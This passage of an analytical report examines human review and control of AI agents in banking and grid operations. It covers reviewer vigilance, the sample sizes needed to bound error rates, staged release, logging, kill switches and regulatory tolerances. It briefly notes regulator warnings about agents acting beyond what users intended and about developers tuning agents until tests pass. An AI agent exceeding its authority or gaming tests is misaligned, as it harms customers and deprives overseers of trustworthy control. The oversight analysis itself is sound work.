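People who rarely find a target may miss it because they stop looking too soon, an explanation discussed in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and instead blamed wandering attention, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Both explanations could apply to someone reading the two-hundredth correct memo of the week. But the fourfold increase may not apply to documents, because these experiments used pictures and a reviewer who has to open a source for every figure has less chance to stop early.

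Even if the reviewer missed four times the share of errors, a better agent would still leave fewer errors overall. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of the errors, 50 remain. If only 10 are wrong and the reviewer misses 40%, 4 remain. But it would be a mistake to assume that the reviewer still catches 90% of errors after the agent improves.

The effect also changes the comparison between reviewing everything and reviewing only flagged cases. In the earlier queue of 1,000 outputs, reviewing everything left 4 of the 20 errors and reviewing only flagged outputs left 5.6, assuming the reviewer was equally careful either way. But errors are much rarer in the full queue than among the flagged outputs. If the reviewer caught only 60% of errors when reading everything, instead of 80%, 8 would remain, and the firm would pay 13 times as much to miss more errors. Reviewing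 everything leaves fewer errors only if the reviewer catches more than 72% of the errors in the full queue.

A firm can make errors less rare by planting known ones in the review queue, but the evidence that this improves detection is limited. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missing rare targets that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen the images. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying people more for finding rare targets reduces these misses, but rarity influenced people's searches more than the reward did.

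Planted errors are also useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch, even if planting them doesn't make reviewers more alert. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as a correct number from the wrong year, because obvious typing errors would inflate the estimate. Software must keep a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

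Limiting workload should also help, though perhaps less than expected. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers made the final decisions after seeing a model's recommendations. The officers added slightly less to profit during peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. They did worse still on complex cases, such as borrowers with loans from other institutions or in an unfamiliar industry. The study was observational, so harder or riskier applications might explain part of these differences.

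In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 30-second limit per puzzle reduced accuracy among people with access to the chatbot from 51.9% to 38.9%. The limit didn't make people who consulted the chatbot noticeably more likely to follow its wrong answers. A reviewer in a hurry may therefore make more mistakes of their own even without trusting the agent more.

Rotating staff could break up the monotony that makes attention wander, but none of these studies tested rotation. The loan results suggest rotating people between tasks they already know, because moving a specialist in farm loans to shipping loans might relieve boredom but make them a worse reviewer.

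### Losing the skill to review

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so operators get the hardest cases. Operators also have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skill fades without practice, so those who seldom do the routine work are less prepared for an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated plants may need more training than before, even though they have less to do on most days.

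Her argument applies closely to agents that escalate only difficult cases. A grid operator who no longer checks ordinary outage requests may forget what a normal one looks like, but still has to judge the abnormal ones. A new employee may never learn what a normal request looks like. In the opinion article *Banking has an AI blind spot*, Thomas (2026) warns that banks are adopting AI while neglecting basic banking education for everyone from new employees to board members.

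Evidence that skill declines comes mainly from medicine. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies detected fewer abnormalities when they worked without it. This kind of comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients, and the result may not apply to reading filings, which is a different task from spotting growths on a screen.

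Reviewers can keep up their skill by regularly working through a random sample of cases before seeing the agent's answers. This also gives the firm an independent check on both the reviewers and the agent. Practicing for rare emergencies requires a simulator. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to compare people working with and without AI suggestions. A utility could use a similar setup to test whether its operators would catch a wrong suggestion and whether they could manage without any.

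### Authority to refuse

A reviewer who finds an error may still approve the output if refusing it would go against their own interests. The loan officers that Chen et al. studied had full authority to overrule the model, but they also had targets for the number of loans they approved. They added less to profit when they were behind their colleagues, late on Fridays, and when they had personal connections to the borrower. In July 2024, the lender began explicitly counting defaults in the officers' evaluations. This weakened most of these effects, but not the pressure from being behind colleagues, and it made the effects of fatigue and complexity worse.

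Reviewers may also be unsure when they are allowed to disagree. In interviews after the experiment with human-resources and banking professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the European Commission's summary concludes that they need guidance on overriding AI recommendations. A firm can provide this guidance by listing the faults that require a refusal, such as a figure without a source. It also has to protect reviewers from pressure to release the output anyway. If managers count the payments a reviewer clears per hour but ignore the errors the reviewer stops, reviewers will have little reason to use their authority to refuse.

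### When imperfect review helps

The mammogram experiment gives some support to the argument that human review helps even when reviewers miss some errors. Without review, all 12 wrong suggestions would have gone uncorrected. The least experienced radiologists corrected about a fifth of them, and the most experienced corrected nearly half.

Human review can add more errors than it removes if reviewers change too many correct outputs. In the main chatbot experiment, people rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they received and 7.3% of the correct ones. At those rates, they would remove more errors than they added only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 27% of the time (7.3/(20.2 + 7.3)). This assumes that the rates stay the same however often the chatbot is wrong, and that every rejected wrong answer leads to a correct one. With pay and feedback, the threshold falls to about 16%, but many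 agents already have error rates below that.

A professional with access to the sources should make far fewer mistaken changes, but even a low rate matters when the agent is usually right. If 50 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer corrects 60% of them, the review removes 30 errors. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 0.5% of the correct outputs, the review adds about 50. Requiring a cited source for every change as well as every claim would help prevent this, as would sending disputed outputs to a second person.

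A reviewer's involvement can also make people trust the result more, whether or not it has improved. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which involving a person increased the uptake of automated decisions but reduced their accuracy. At the German savings bank, Yang and colleagues found that customers followed advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments. The customers benefited because the advice was good. But the effect came mainly from emotional trust in the banker rather than a belief that the advice was better, so a banker's approval could also make bad advice more persuasive.

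## Showing that an agent is reliable enough, before and after release

If an agent rarely makes errors, reviewers who miss some of them may still be good enough, so a firm needs to know the agent's error rate. A short test can reveal a high error rate, but showing that errors are rare takes thousands of cases.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

If an agent's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean test rules out, with 95% confidence, any error rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

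p ≈ 3/n,

which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n cases without an error. If the test finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

| Claimed error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

In EY's paper on managing hallucination risk, Shoeibi and colleagues give what they call a hypothetical audit threshold of fewer than one unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs. Showing that an agent meets it would take about 3,000 outputs with no unsupported claims. Checking them would take 1,500 hours at half an hour each. If the checkers catch only 80% of errors, the test would need 3,750 outputs.

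Some published claims rest on much smaller tests. In *Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation in High-Stakes Applications*, Hiriyanna and Zhao (2025) report that their system "completely" prevented hallucination in the scenarios they tested. They used 100 questions, and the system passed 12 of them to a person. Even with no errors in the other 88, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3.4%. They also scored the answers automatically, without an expert, so they may have missed some errors.

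A good agent can easily fail a test that allows no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. A firm that expects a few errors should plan a larger test that allows for them and set its size in advance. If the firm instead repeats the 3,000-case test until the agent passes, an agent that errs once in 1,000 cases has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

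The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a test has 100 questions about each of 30 filings. An agent that misreads the layout of one filing may get all 100 questions about that filing wrong, so the test is closer to 30 independent cases than to 3,000. Running the same case again doesn't add an independent case either, though it does show whether the agent is consistent.

The test cases must also be representative. Good performance on large American companies is weak evidence of how the agent will handle small foreign ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that good results must carry over to cases outside the test. They may not carry over if developers kept adjusting the agent until it passed.

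### Why rare, severe errors escape

Suppose an agent makes a $5 million mistake once in 50,000 outputs. It has a 55% chance of completing a 30,000-case test without making one. At 1,000 outputs a day, the mistake would occur about once every 50 days. The average loss would be $100 per output, which is more than the $40 review in the earlier examples. The firm could therefore lose money if it dropped human review because the agent made no such mistake in the test.

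*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies volume by failure rate, and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in the number of failures to expect at scale.

Kaur calculates how much a test without errors should change someone's mind. If a firm thinks an agent's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, 520 cases without an error lower the probability that it is 1% from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 43%. Kaur writes about tests for harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to false claims.

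Targeted tests help by including more of the cases where the agent is likely to fail. Suppose 1% of outage requests arrive after a storm has changed the network's layout, and an agent gets 4% of those wrong. A random test of 2,000 requests would include about 20 post-storm requests, and the agent would have a 44% chance of getting all 20 right. A test with 1,000 post-storm requests and 1,000 ordinary ones would reveal about 40 errors on the post-storm requests.

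The raw error rate in this targeted test would be misleading, because half its cases come from after storms. Weighted by how often post-storm requests occur, the storm errors affect 0.04% of all requests. Finding no errors in the 1,000 ordinary requests shows only that the error rate for such requests is below about 0.3%. A firm therefore needs a targeted test to find weaknesses and a large random test to estimate the overall error rate.

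Software can also learn which cases to target. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models many versions of school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few inputs. In a problem about juggling, 82% of one model's failures occurred when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. The researchers' method runs some cases, draws more from the areas where failures occur, and then reweights the results to match the normal mix of cases.

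In the best case, random testing needed 156 times as many runs as this method to produce an equally precise estimate. For the other pairs of model and problem, the reduction in runs ranged from none to about 17-fold. The method needs thousands of cases with known answers, which a bank could generate for simple sums but not for compliance judgments. It also can't target likely failures until it has found a first one.

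People can choose some targets from experience, such as amended filings or group holdings. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a test for anti-money-laundering work that gives the model slightly conflicting or incomplete evidence. The researchers measured whether the model listed what was unknown or made up the missing facts. They also counted wrong amounts, nonexistent policies and unsupported statements.

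A targeted test is most informative when unsafe agents usually fail it and safe ones usually pass. If both fail equally often, passing is no evidence of safety. Kaur gives the example of a test that 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones fail. Passing it once is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 error-free cases in an ordinary test for an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Releasing an agent in stages

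Even a large test can't include everything that happens in real work, so a firm can give an agent authority gradually. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has four stages, from assistance to broad autonomy, and recommends that promotion to each new stage depend on demonstrated reliability. The five stages below start earlier, before the agent affects anyone's work.

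| Stage | What to measure | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Errors by type and severity, coverage, errors that get past the checks | A severe error, or an upper bound above the firm's limit |
| Running beside staff, without effect | Disagreements with staff, missing data, delays | A kind of error that the replay didn't reveal |
| Advice only | Quality of final decisions with and without the agent, planted errors caught | Worse decisions, or staff approving planted errors |
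| Action within limits | Errors among released actions, blocked attempts, time to undo an action | A severe error, or an action that staff can't undo in time |
| Wider authority | The same measures for each type of case, and total possible loss | A rise in errors, or conditions that earlier stages didn't cover |

The firm should write down the exact limits before each stage, because people who have invested in an agent may find reasons to excuse its errors.

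In a replay, the agent must have only the information available at the time. Otherwise, an agent reviewing a 2024 loan application could find out from a later record that the borrower defaulted.

A replay can also help a firm decide which cases to send to a person, but trying many rules on the same cases and keeping the best one exaggerates its performance. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing the cheapest rule that meets a reliability target on one set of cases, then testing it unchanged on another. They applied the method to audits of medical records, with 16 systems and 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. That target is far too low for most financial work, but the gap shows that accuracy alone is a poor guide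 to how many reviewers a firm will need.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) instead tests all candidate rules together and allows for the chance that one passes by luck. Unlike the conformal method described earlier, it limits the error rate among the answers the AI releases. This requires experts to judge the answers each rule would release.

Running the agent beside staff on live work can reveal problems that a replay misses, such as a late data feed. Staff shouldn't see the agent's answers before making their own decisions. When the agent and staff disagree, someone who doesn't know which answer is the agent's should decide which is right. That person should also check some cases where they agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

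This stage can take a long time. California's grid operator has about 500 requests a night. At that rate, testing 3,000 cases takes six nights and testing 30,000 takes two months, or longer if the test must include a heat wave.

At the advice-only stage, an agent should be judged mainly by whether it helps staff make better decisions. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a randomized trial of a fraud-review system at the Chinese retailer JD.com. The company sent 80% of live requests to the new system and kept 20% on the old one, which wrote explanations from templates. Average review time fell from 15.24 minutes to 3.13, and the share of outputs that experts accepted rose from 31% to 82%. The random split makes it fairly clear that the new system caused these changes. But experts can accept wrong outputs, and reviews may have been faster because experts were checking less. To test whether decisions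 improved, JD.com could have other experts decide a sample of cases from both groups without seeing either system's output.

Smaller trials can still help with design. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), three analysts spent a month using a system that identifies money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move funds. They found that its written explanations made alerts easier to sort and drew attention to warning signs they might not usually monitor, though this feedback doesn't establish an error rate. In *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (2026), 51 analysts and other practitioners tried a system for monitoring the risks of housing guarantees. Its reports were fluent but still contained unsupported claims, and the institution left final decisions to its staff.

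Good results at the advice-only stage can overstate how well the agent will do alone. If an agent gets 1% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, only 0.2% of final decisions are wrong. If the firm then removes the reviewers, the error rate rises fivefold, to 1%. The firm therefore has to use the agent's uncorrected answers to decide whether it is ready to work alone.

When the agent starts to act, the first limits should keep any mistake small and reversible. For example, it might pay known suppliers up to $500, with an hour's delay before the money leaves. The firm can raise one limit at a time, so it knows which change caused any new problem. The agent shouldn't be allowed to do something just because it can. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) treats permission to execute code as a separate control for this reason.

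Some agents already have wide authority. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents, each with its own account, that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days and called the model 7.5 million times in total. Those calls amount to far fewer than 7.5 million independent tests, because every agent used the same model in the same small market, so a sudden price change could mislead thousands of them at once. The researchers therefore grouped results by day when calculating uncertainty.

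It is harder to tell how far banks have gone. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise taking claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because there is no clear definition. A bank that reports using agents could be at any of these stages.

### Sampling and logging

After release, the firm should keep checking a random sample of accepted outputs as well as the flagged ones. Hiriyanna and Zhao recommend having people evaluate 50 to 100 high-confidence answers a week. If the error rate jumps to 5%, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one error. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, a sample of 100 has only a 39% chance. To claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000, the firm needs to check 3,000 outputs and find no errors, which takes 30 weeks at 100 a week.

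A firm can also monitor signs that errors may be increasing. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) lists several, including how often reviewers overrule the system, whether the documents it searches are intact, and how it performs when the mix of cases changes. Shoeibi and colleagues add the abstention rate and the time taken to correct an error. These measures are quick to collect but ambiguous. For example, a falling abstention rate could mean the agent has better data or has begun to guess.

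To trace a number, staff need a log of the question, the model and prompt versions, the records retrieved, each tool request with its full result, and any change a reviewer made. If a memo gives the wrong debt figure, for example, the log might show that the agent took it from the original filing after the company had issued an amended one. Staff could then search for every other memo that used the original filing. Without the log, they could correct only the memo that someone questioned.

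The log has to record failures too. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a test of software that checks shipping documents and sends some of them to a language model. In one run, every call to the model failed, but the test program didn't log the calls, and the software labeled the affected documents "default-pass". The researchers found the problem by examining the reasons attached to each decision. A firm that looked only at how many documents passed might not have noticed that the calls had failed.

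A safer default is to send such cases to a person, as Shamseldein intends Grid-Mind to do when its solver fails. Grid-Mind also reports whether its server, model and solver are available, so a utility can detect an outage.

### Retesting after a change

Test results for an agent apply only to the version tested. A new model can make different mistakes, and so can the same model with a new prompt, tool or database. In the trading study, the software around the model, including the prompt templates and the way it presented market data, determined how the agents behaved. A firm should therefore retest the agent after changing any of these, and ask its supplier to announce model updates in advance.

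*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping every past failure in the test set. Staff can update or retire a case that no longer applies, but they can't remove one just to let a new version pass. Because a model's output can vary between runs even on its most predictable setting, the method repeats each case and counts it as passed only if every run succeeds. An agent that gets a case right 95% of the time has a 66% chance of passing all eight runs if the case is repeated eight times. For rules about safety, authority and abstention, every case must pass.

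Comparing the old and new versions of an agent case by case gives more information than comparing their total failures. Suppose that on the same 1,000 cases, the old version fails 20 and the new one fails 15. The new version may have fixed 12 cases and broken seven others. That split could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence of improvement. Staff should also look at each of the seven new failures, because one of them may be worse than all 12 that the update fixed.

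Passing tests on old failures doesn't establish an agent's overall error rate, because those cases aren't a representative sample and developers may have fixed them without fixing the underlying weakness. After a major change, the firm should test the agent on new cases and move it back at least to running beside staff.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that staff may not notice when an agent does something unexpected, and that the damage can compound while the agent keeps working in a bank's systems. If an agent places ten orders a minute and nobody notices a mistake for 15 minutes, it can place 150 bad orders. With a limit of $20,000 per order, those orders could total $3 million. A limit on the total value of orders would contain the loss even if nobody noticed the mistake.

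The means of stopping the agent should be outside its control. Staff need to be able to cut off its access to payment or control systems and cancel any pending actions. Stopping the agent partway through a job can also cause problems. For example, it may have bought one security but not yet sold another to offset the risk. Each job therefore needs a safe stopping point or a person who can finish it.

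To undo an agent's action, staff need a record of the earlier state and a tested way to restore it. Even then, switching a power line back in could cause a new overload if grid conditions have changed since the agent switched it out. A firm should rehearse and time the steps for undoing an action before letting an agent act alone.

*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European authorities are examining banks' use of agents and their ability to recover from serious disruptions. EY's paper includes a template for recording an incident's cause, the systems affected, the immediate response and the lessons learned. The template describes how EY intends to respond to incidents, but it isn't evidence that the response works.

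### The shortage of public incidents

A brief search of public sources found no confirmed case of a language-model agent's false output causing a loss at a financial firm or a fault on a power grid. A longer search might well find some, particularly in finance. The Deloitte report with invented references is a documented failure at a firm that also does audits, but the report was about welfare policy.

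The financial industry appears to expect such losses. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* notes that FINRA, in its 2026 oversight report, warned brokers about hallucinations and about agents that act beyond what the user intended. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London began offering insurance through the startup Armilla to cover court claims from people harmed by a faulty AI product. Neither the warning nor the insurance shows how often losses occur.

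In energy, the lack of known incidents partly reflects how little authority these agents have. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes its software for transmission operators as a first step, and lists human oversight and traceability among the requirements for industrial use. Where people still make the final decisions, as at California's grid operator, a lack of incidents may mean that agents and reviewers work well together, but it doesn't show what would happen without the reviewers.

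No one can estimate an error rate from the absence of known incidents without knowing how many actions agents have taken and what fraction of failures become public. If only one failure in ten becomes public, the upper bound on the failure rate after n actions with no known incident is about 30/n instead of 3/n. A utility that corrects a bad study before acting on it has little reason to announce the mistake. Even after a loss, investigators may blame the employee who approved the action, especially if nobody logged what the agent told the employee.

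## How much error finance, energy and other sectors accept

A test can show that an agent makes one error in 2,000 outputs, but not whether that rate is acceptable. To decide that, a firm sets its risk tolerance, the frequency and severity of error that it or its regulator will accept in a given use. This limit should depend on the harm an error would do rather than on the agent's measured error rate, because the harm stays the same when the firm switches models.

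A usable limit must specify what counts as an error, whether errors are counted before or after human review, and what the rate is a share of. Suppose a firm accepts one wrong payment in 10,000. At 100 payments a day, that is one wrong payment every 100 days, but at 10,000 a day it is one every day. A firm that cares about its total losses should therefore set a yearly limit on errors, so that the permitted error rate falls as volume grows.

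Errors of different severity also need different limits. A payments desk might accept ten late payments a month and one misdirected but recovered payment a year, but no payment above $1 million to the wrong account. It can monitor the first two limits by counting errors, but not the third, because a year without such an error doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The desk has to enforce the third limit another way, such as by barring the agent from making payments that large.

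### Materiality and the US guidance on bank models

Finance has long sorted errors by materiality. In accounting, an error is material if it would probably affect a reasonable investor's decision. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of profit, which is $10 million for a company that earns $200 million. In 1999, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission warned against relying on such a percentage alone. Even a $2 million error can be material if it hides the company's failure to meet analysts' forecasts.

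An accounting threshold is a poor guide to how much error an agent may make elsewhere in the firm. A $40,000 mistake wouldn't matter in that company's annual accounts, but the same mistake in a customer's pension statement could ruin the customer.

The other meaning concerns the models that banks use to make decisions. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

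Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio it affects. As for purpose, models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank as riskier. A model that prices $20 billion of mortgages therefore deserves much more scrutiny than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch, even if their percentage errors are the same. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

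The regulators also consider a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and problems in its data. They warn that an accurate model can still be risky if the bank misuses it. They don't set an acceptable error rate. Instead, the bank compares the model's output with what happened and judges the difference against its own thresholds.

SR 26-2 isn't binding. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

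A footnote leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but banks are still supposed to use their own risk-management practices to decide what controls these systems need. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have to face the risks without definitive guidance.

The footnote means that SR 26-2 covers only part of some systems. If an agent collects an applicant's records, sends the figures to a conventional credit-scoring model and writes up the result, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that chose its inputs. The agents in NumTrace seldom miscopied a number but often attached it to the wrong company or period, so the agent may be more likely to make errors than the scoring model.

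The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, would come "in the near future". In August, *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), an article by the software vendor CIMCON, said the request had not yet been issued and had no published timeline. Searches in early December did not find the request, though they could have missed it.

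### What bank examiners look for

In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework that gives OCC examiners more specific help in evaluating how banks use AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence". The framework suggests that stronger controls may suit uses where a failure would do more harm (OCC, 2026). A bank can classify a use by its potential consequences, the agent's authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents.

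Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse a decision and how the decision affects customers. It adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do material harm. Like SR 26-2, the framework has no enforceable standards, but it shows banks what examiners may ask about.

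The OCC doesn't require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI (the total AI risk the board is willing to take). AI errors instead count toward existing categories such as operational or credit risk. This makes sense for a single error, since a customer whose payment is misdirected loses the same amount whether a clerk or an agent sent it. But if a bank uses one language model for payments, lending and compliance, a faulty update could cause errors in all three while each department stayed within its own limit. The OCC says its framework doesn't imply that banks must add up their AI risk. SR 26-2 recommends assessing the combined risk of conventional models, especially those that share data or assumptions, and banks would do well to apply that advice to agents too.

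State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

Other regulators are concentrating on whether banks can contain a failure. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The sources also said the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A recovery plan assumes some failures will happen and limits how long the disruption lasts. UK rules already require large banks to set such a limit, called an impact tolerance, for each important service. A bank might decide,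 for instance, that customers can go without payments for at most a day. Such a limit reduces the harm from an agent that fails visibly, but it doesn't help with a false figure that nobody notices.

It is unclear how ready banks are to stop a faulty agent. CIMCON cites a survey of 230 banking professionals in which 72% named either kill switches or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. The survey doesn't establish CIMCON's conclusion that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could shut down a malfunctioning model. A bank's least-prepared area may still be adequate, and some of the 72% may have been worried only about reporting.

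Some limits on error come from laws that don't mention AI. US lenders, for example, have to give an applicant specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. If an agent invents a reason for one refusal, the lender may have broken the law even if the agent explained the other 9,999 correctly, because each applicant has a separate right to an accurate explanation.

### Where energy agencies draw the line

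Energy companies separate their office computers from their operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, uses this separation to sort AI systems. Its levels run from 0, for sensors and other field devices, to 4 and 5, for business networks. Typically, conventional predictive models work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the control network.

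The agencies cite hallucination as one reason for caution. They warn that a plausible but false answer could lead operators to run equipment in unsafe conditions, and conclude that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property from events such as a chemical release or dam failure. The guidance is strongly worded but not legally binding.

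It doesn't rule out letting an agent summarize alarms for an operator. The agent makes no safety decision itself, but if it leaves out an important alarm, the operator may make a bad one. The agencies warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed. A language model's errors can therefore affect safety decisions even when the model is kept out of the control system. A utility could reduce the risk by leaving the original alarm screen in view and using the agent's summary only to help operators find related records.

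The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and having the process revert to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI fails. They prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system, so that the system doesn't need constant access to the network. An agent that receives data this way can write a false report but can't open a circuit breaker. A utility can therefore tolerate a higher error rate from this agent than from one that sends commands, provided staff check each report before acting on it.

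The guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI that predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. To count as a success, the system has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improve the equipment's overall effectiveness by 10%. Its data collection can use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. But the example sets no numerical limit on missed failures. The only requirements for accuracy are "reliable" detection and "rare" false alarms, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. A real utility would also need a limit on missed failures, because an unexpected breakdown could cost far more than an early replacement.

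### Why reliability targets don't convert into hallucination rates

Many grid planners in North America aim for enough generating capacity that supply falls short of demand on no more than one day in ten years, on average. A one-hour shortfall counts as a full day, so the target allows much less than 24 hours of lost power. It covers only shortages of generation, not the fallen local lines that cause most power cuts.

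The planners' target doesn't translate directly into a permitted hallucination rate, because it counts days on which customers lose power, whereas a hallucination rate counts false claims, most of which may have nothing to do with whether the lights stay on. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so a direct translation would allow one error in 3,650 requests. California's grid operator has about 500 outage requests a night, or 1.8 million in ten years, so an agent with that error rate would make about 500 errors in that time, or roughly one a week. Giving a wrong phone number 500 times would be harmless, but putting an overloaded line into service 500 times would be a disaster.

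Functional safety, the engineering of automatic protection, also sets limits on failure. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for functions such as shutting a valve when pressure gets too high. For functions that are rarely needed, each level limits the average probability that the function will fail when a dangerous situation arises.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted probability of failure when needed |
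|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The expected number of accidents a year is this probability multiplied by the number of dangerous situations a year. If pressure gets too high once in ten years and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 times, there will be one accident in 10,000 years on average. If an agent sends 100 commands a day and one in 1,000 of them raises the pressure too far, the shutdown will be needed about 36 times a year. The average time between accidents then falls to about 27 years, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before. Engineers would also have to assess the shutdown differently, because the probabilities in the table apply only to functions needed at most once a year.

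These probabilities describe random faults in hardware, such as a valve that sticks. The standard addresses software mistakes mainly through design and testing requirements, because a programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. Hallucinations are more like software mistakes, since an agent that misreads one table may misread every table with the same layout.

To compare a hallucination rate with any of these targets, a utility would have to estimate how many false claims lead to an action, how many of those actions are dangerous and how many dangerous actions its other safeguards miss. Nuclear engineers do a similar calculation for equipment and staff. They estimate the frequency of each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor's core, then compare the total with a US benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. They could include an agent's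 errors only if they knew which sequences those errors affected.

### Grid and nuclear rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, which apply whether or not operators use AI. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but a control room's legal duties come from the standards. Certified operators must staff the control room. Transmission operators must make sure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least once every 30 minutes, and grid operators have at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of the most critical operating limits.

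These deadlines affect how much error an operator can accept, although the standards don't set a permitted hallucination rate. If an agent wrongly reports that the grid is within its limits, the operator may lose much of the 30 minutes before discovering the problem. If the same false statement appeared in a study of next month's maintenance, someone would have weeks to find it.

US nuclear rules require plants to identify and correct conditions adverse to quality promptly, and they don't permit any fraction to be missed. In the Idaho National Laboratory comparison, the model usually agreed with staff, but a plant relying on the model alone would have had trouble citing that agreement to excuse the adverse conditions the model missed. Staff also miss some conditions, so plants depend on repeated inspections and several layers of review to find what the first screening missed.

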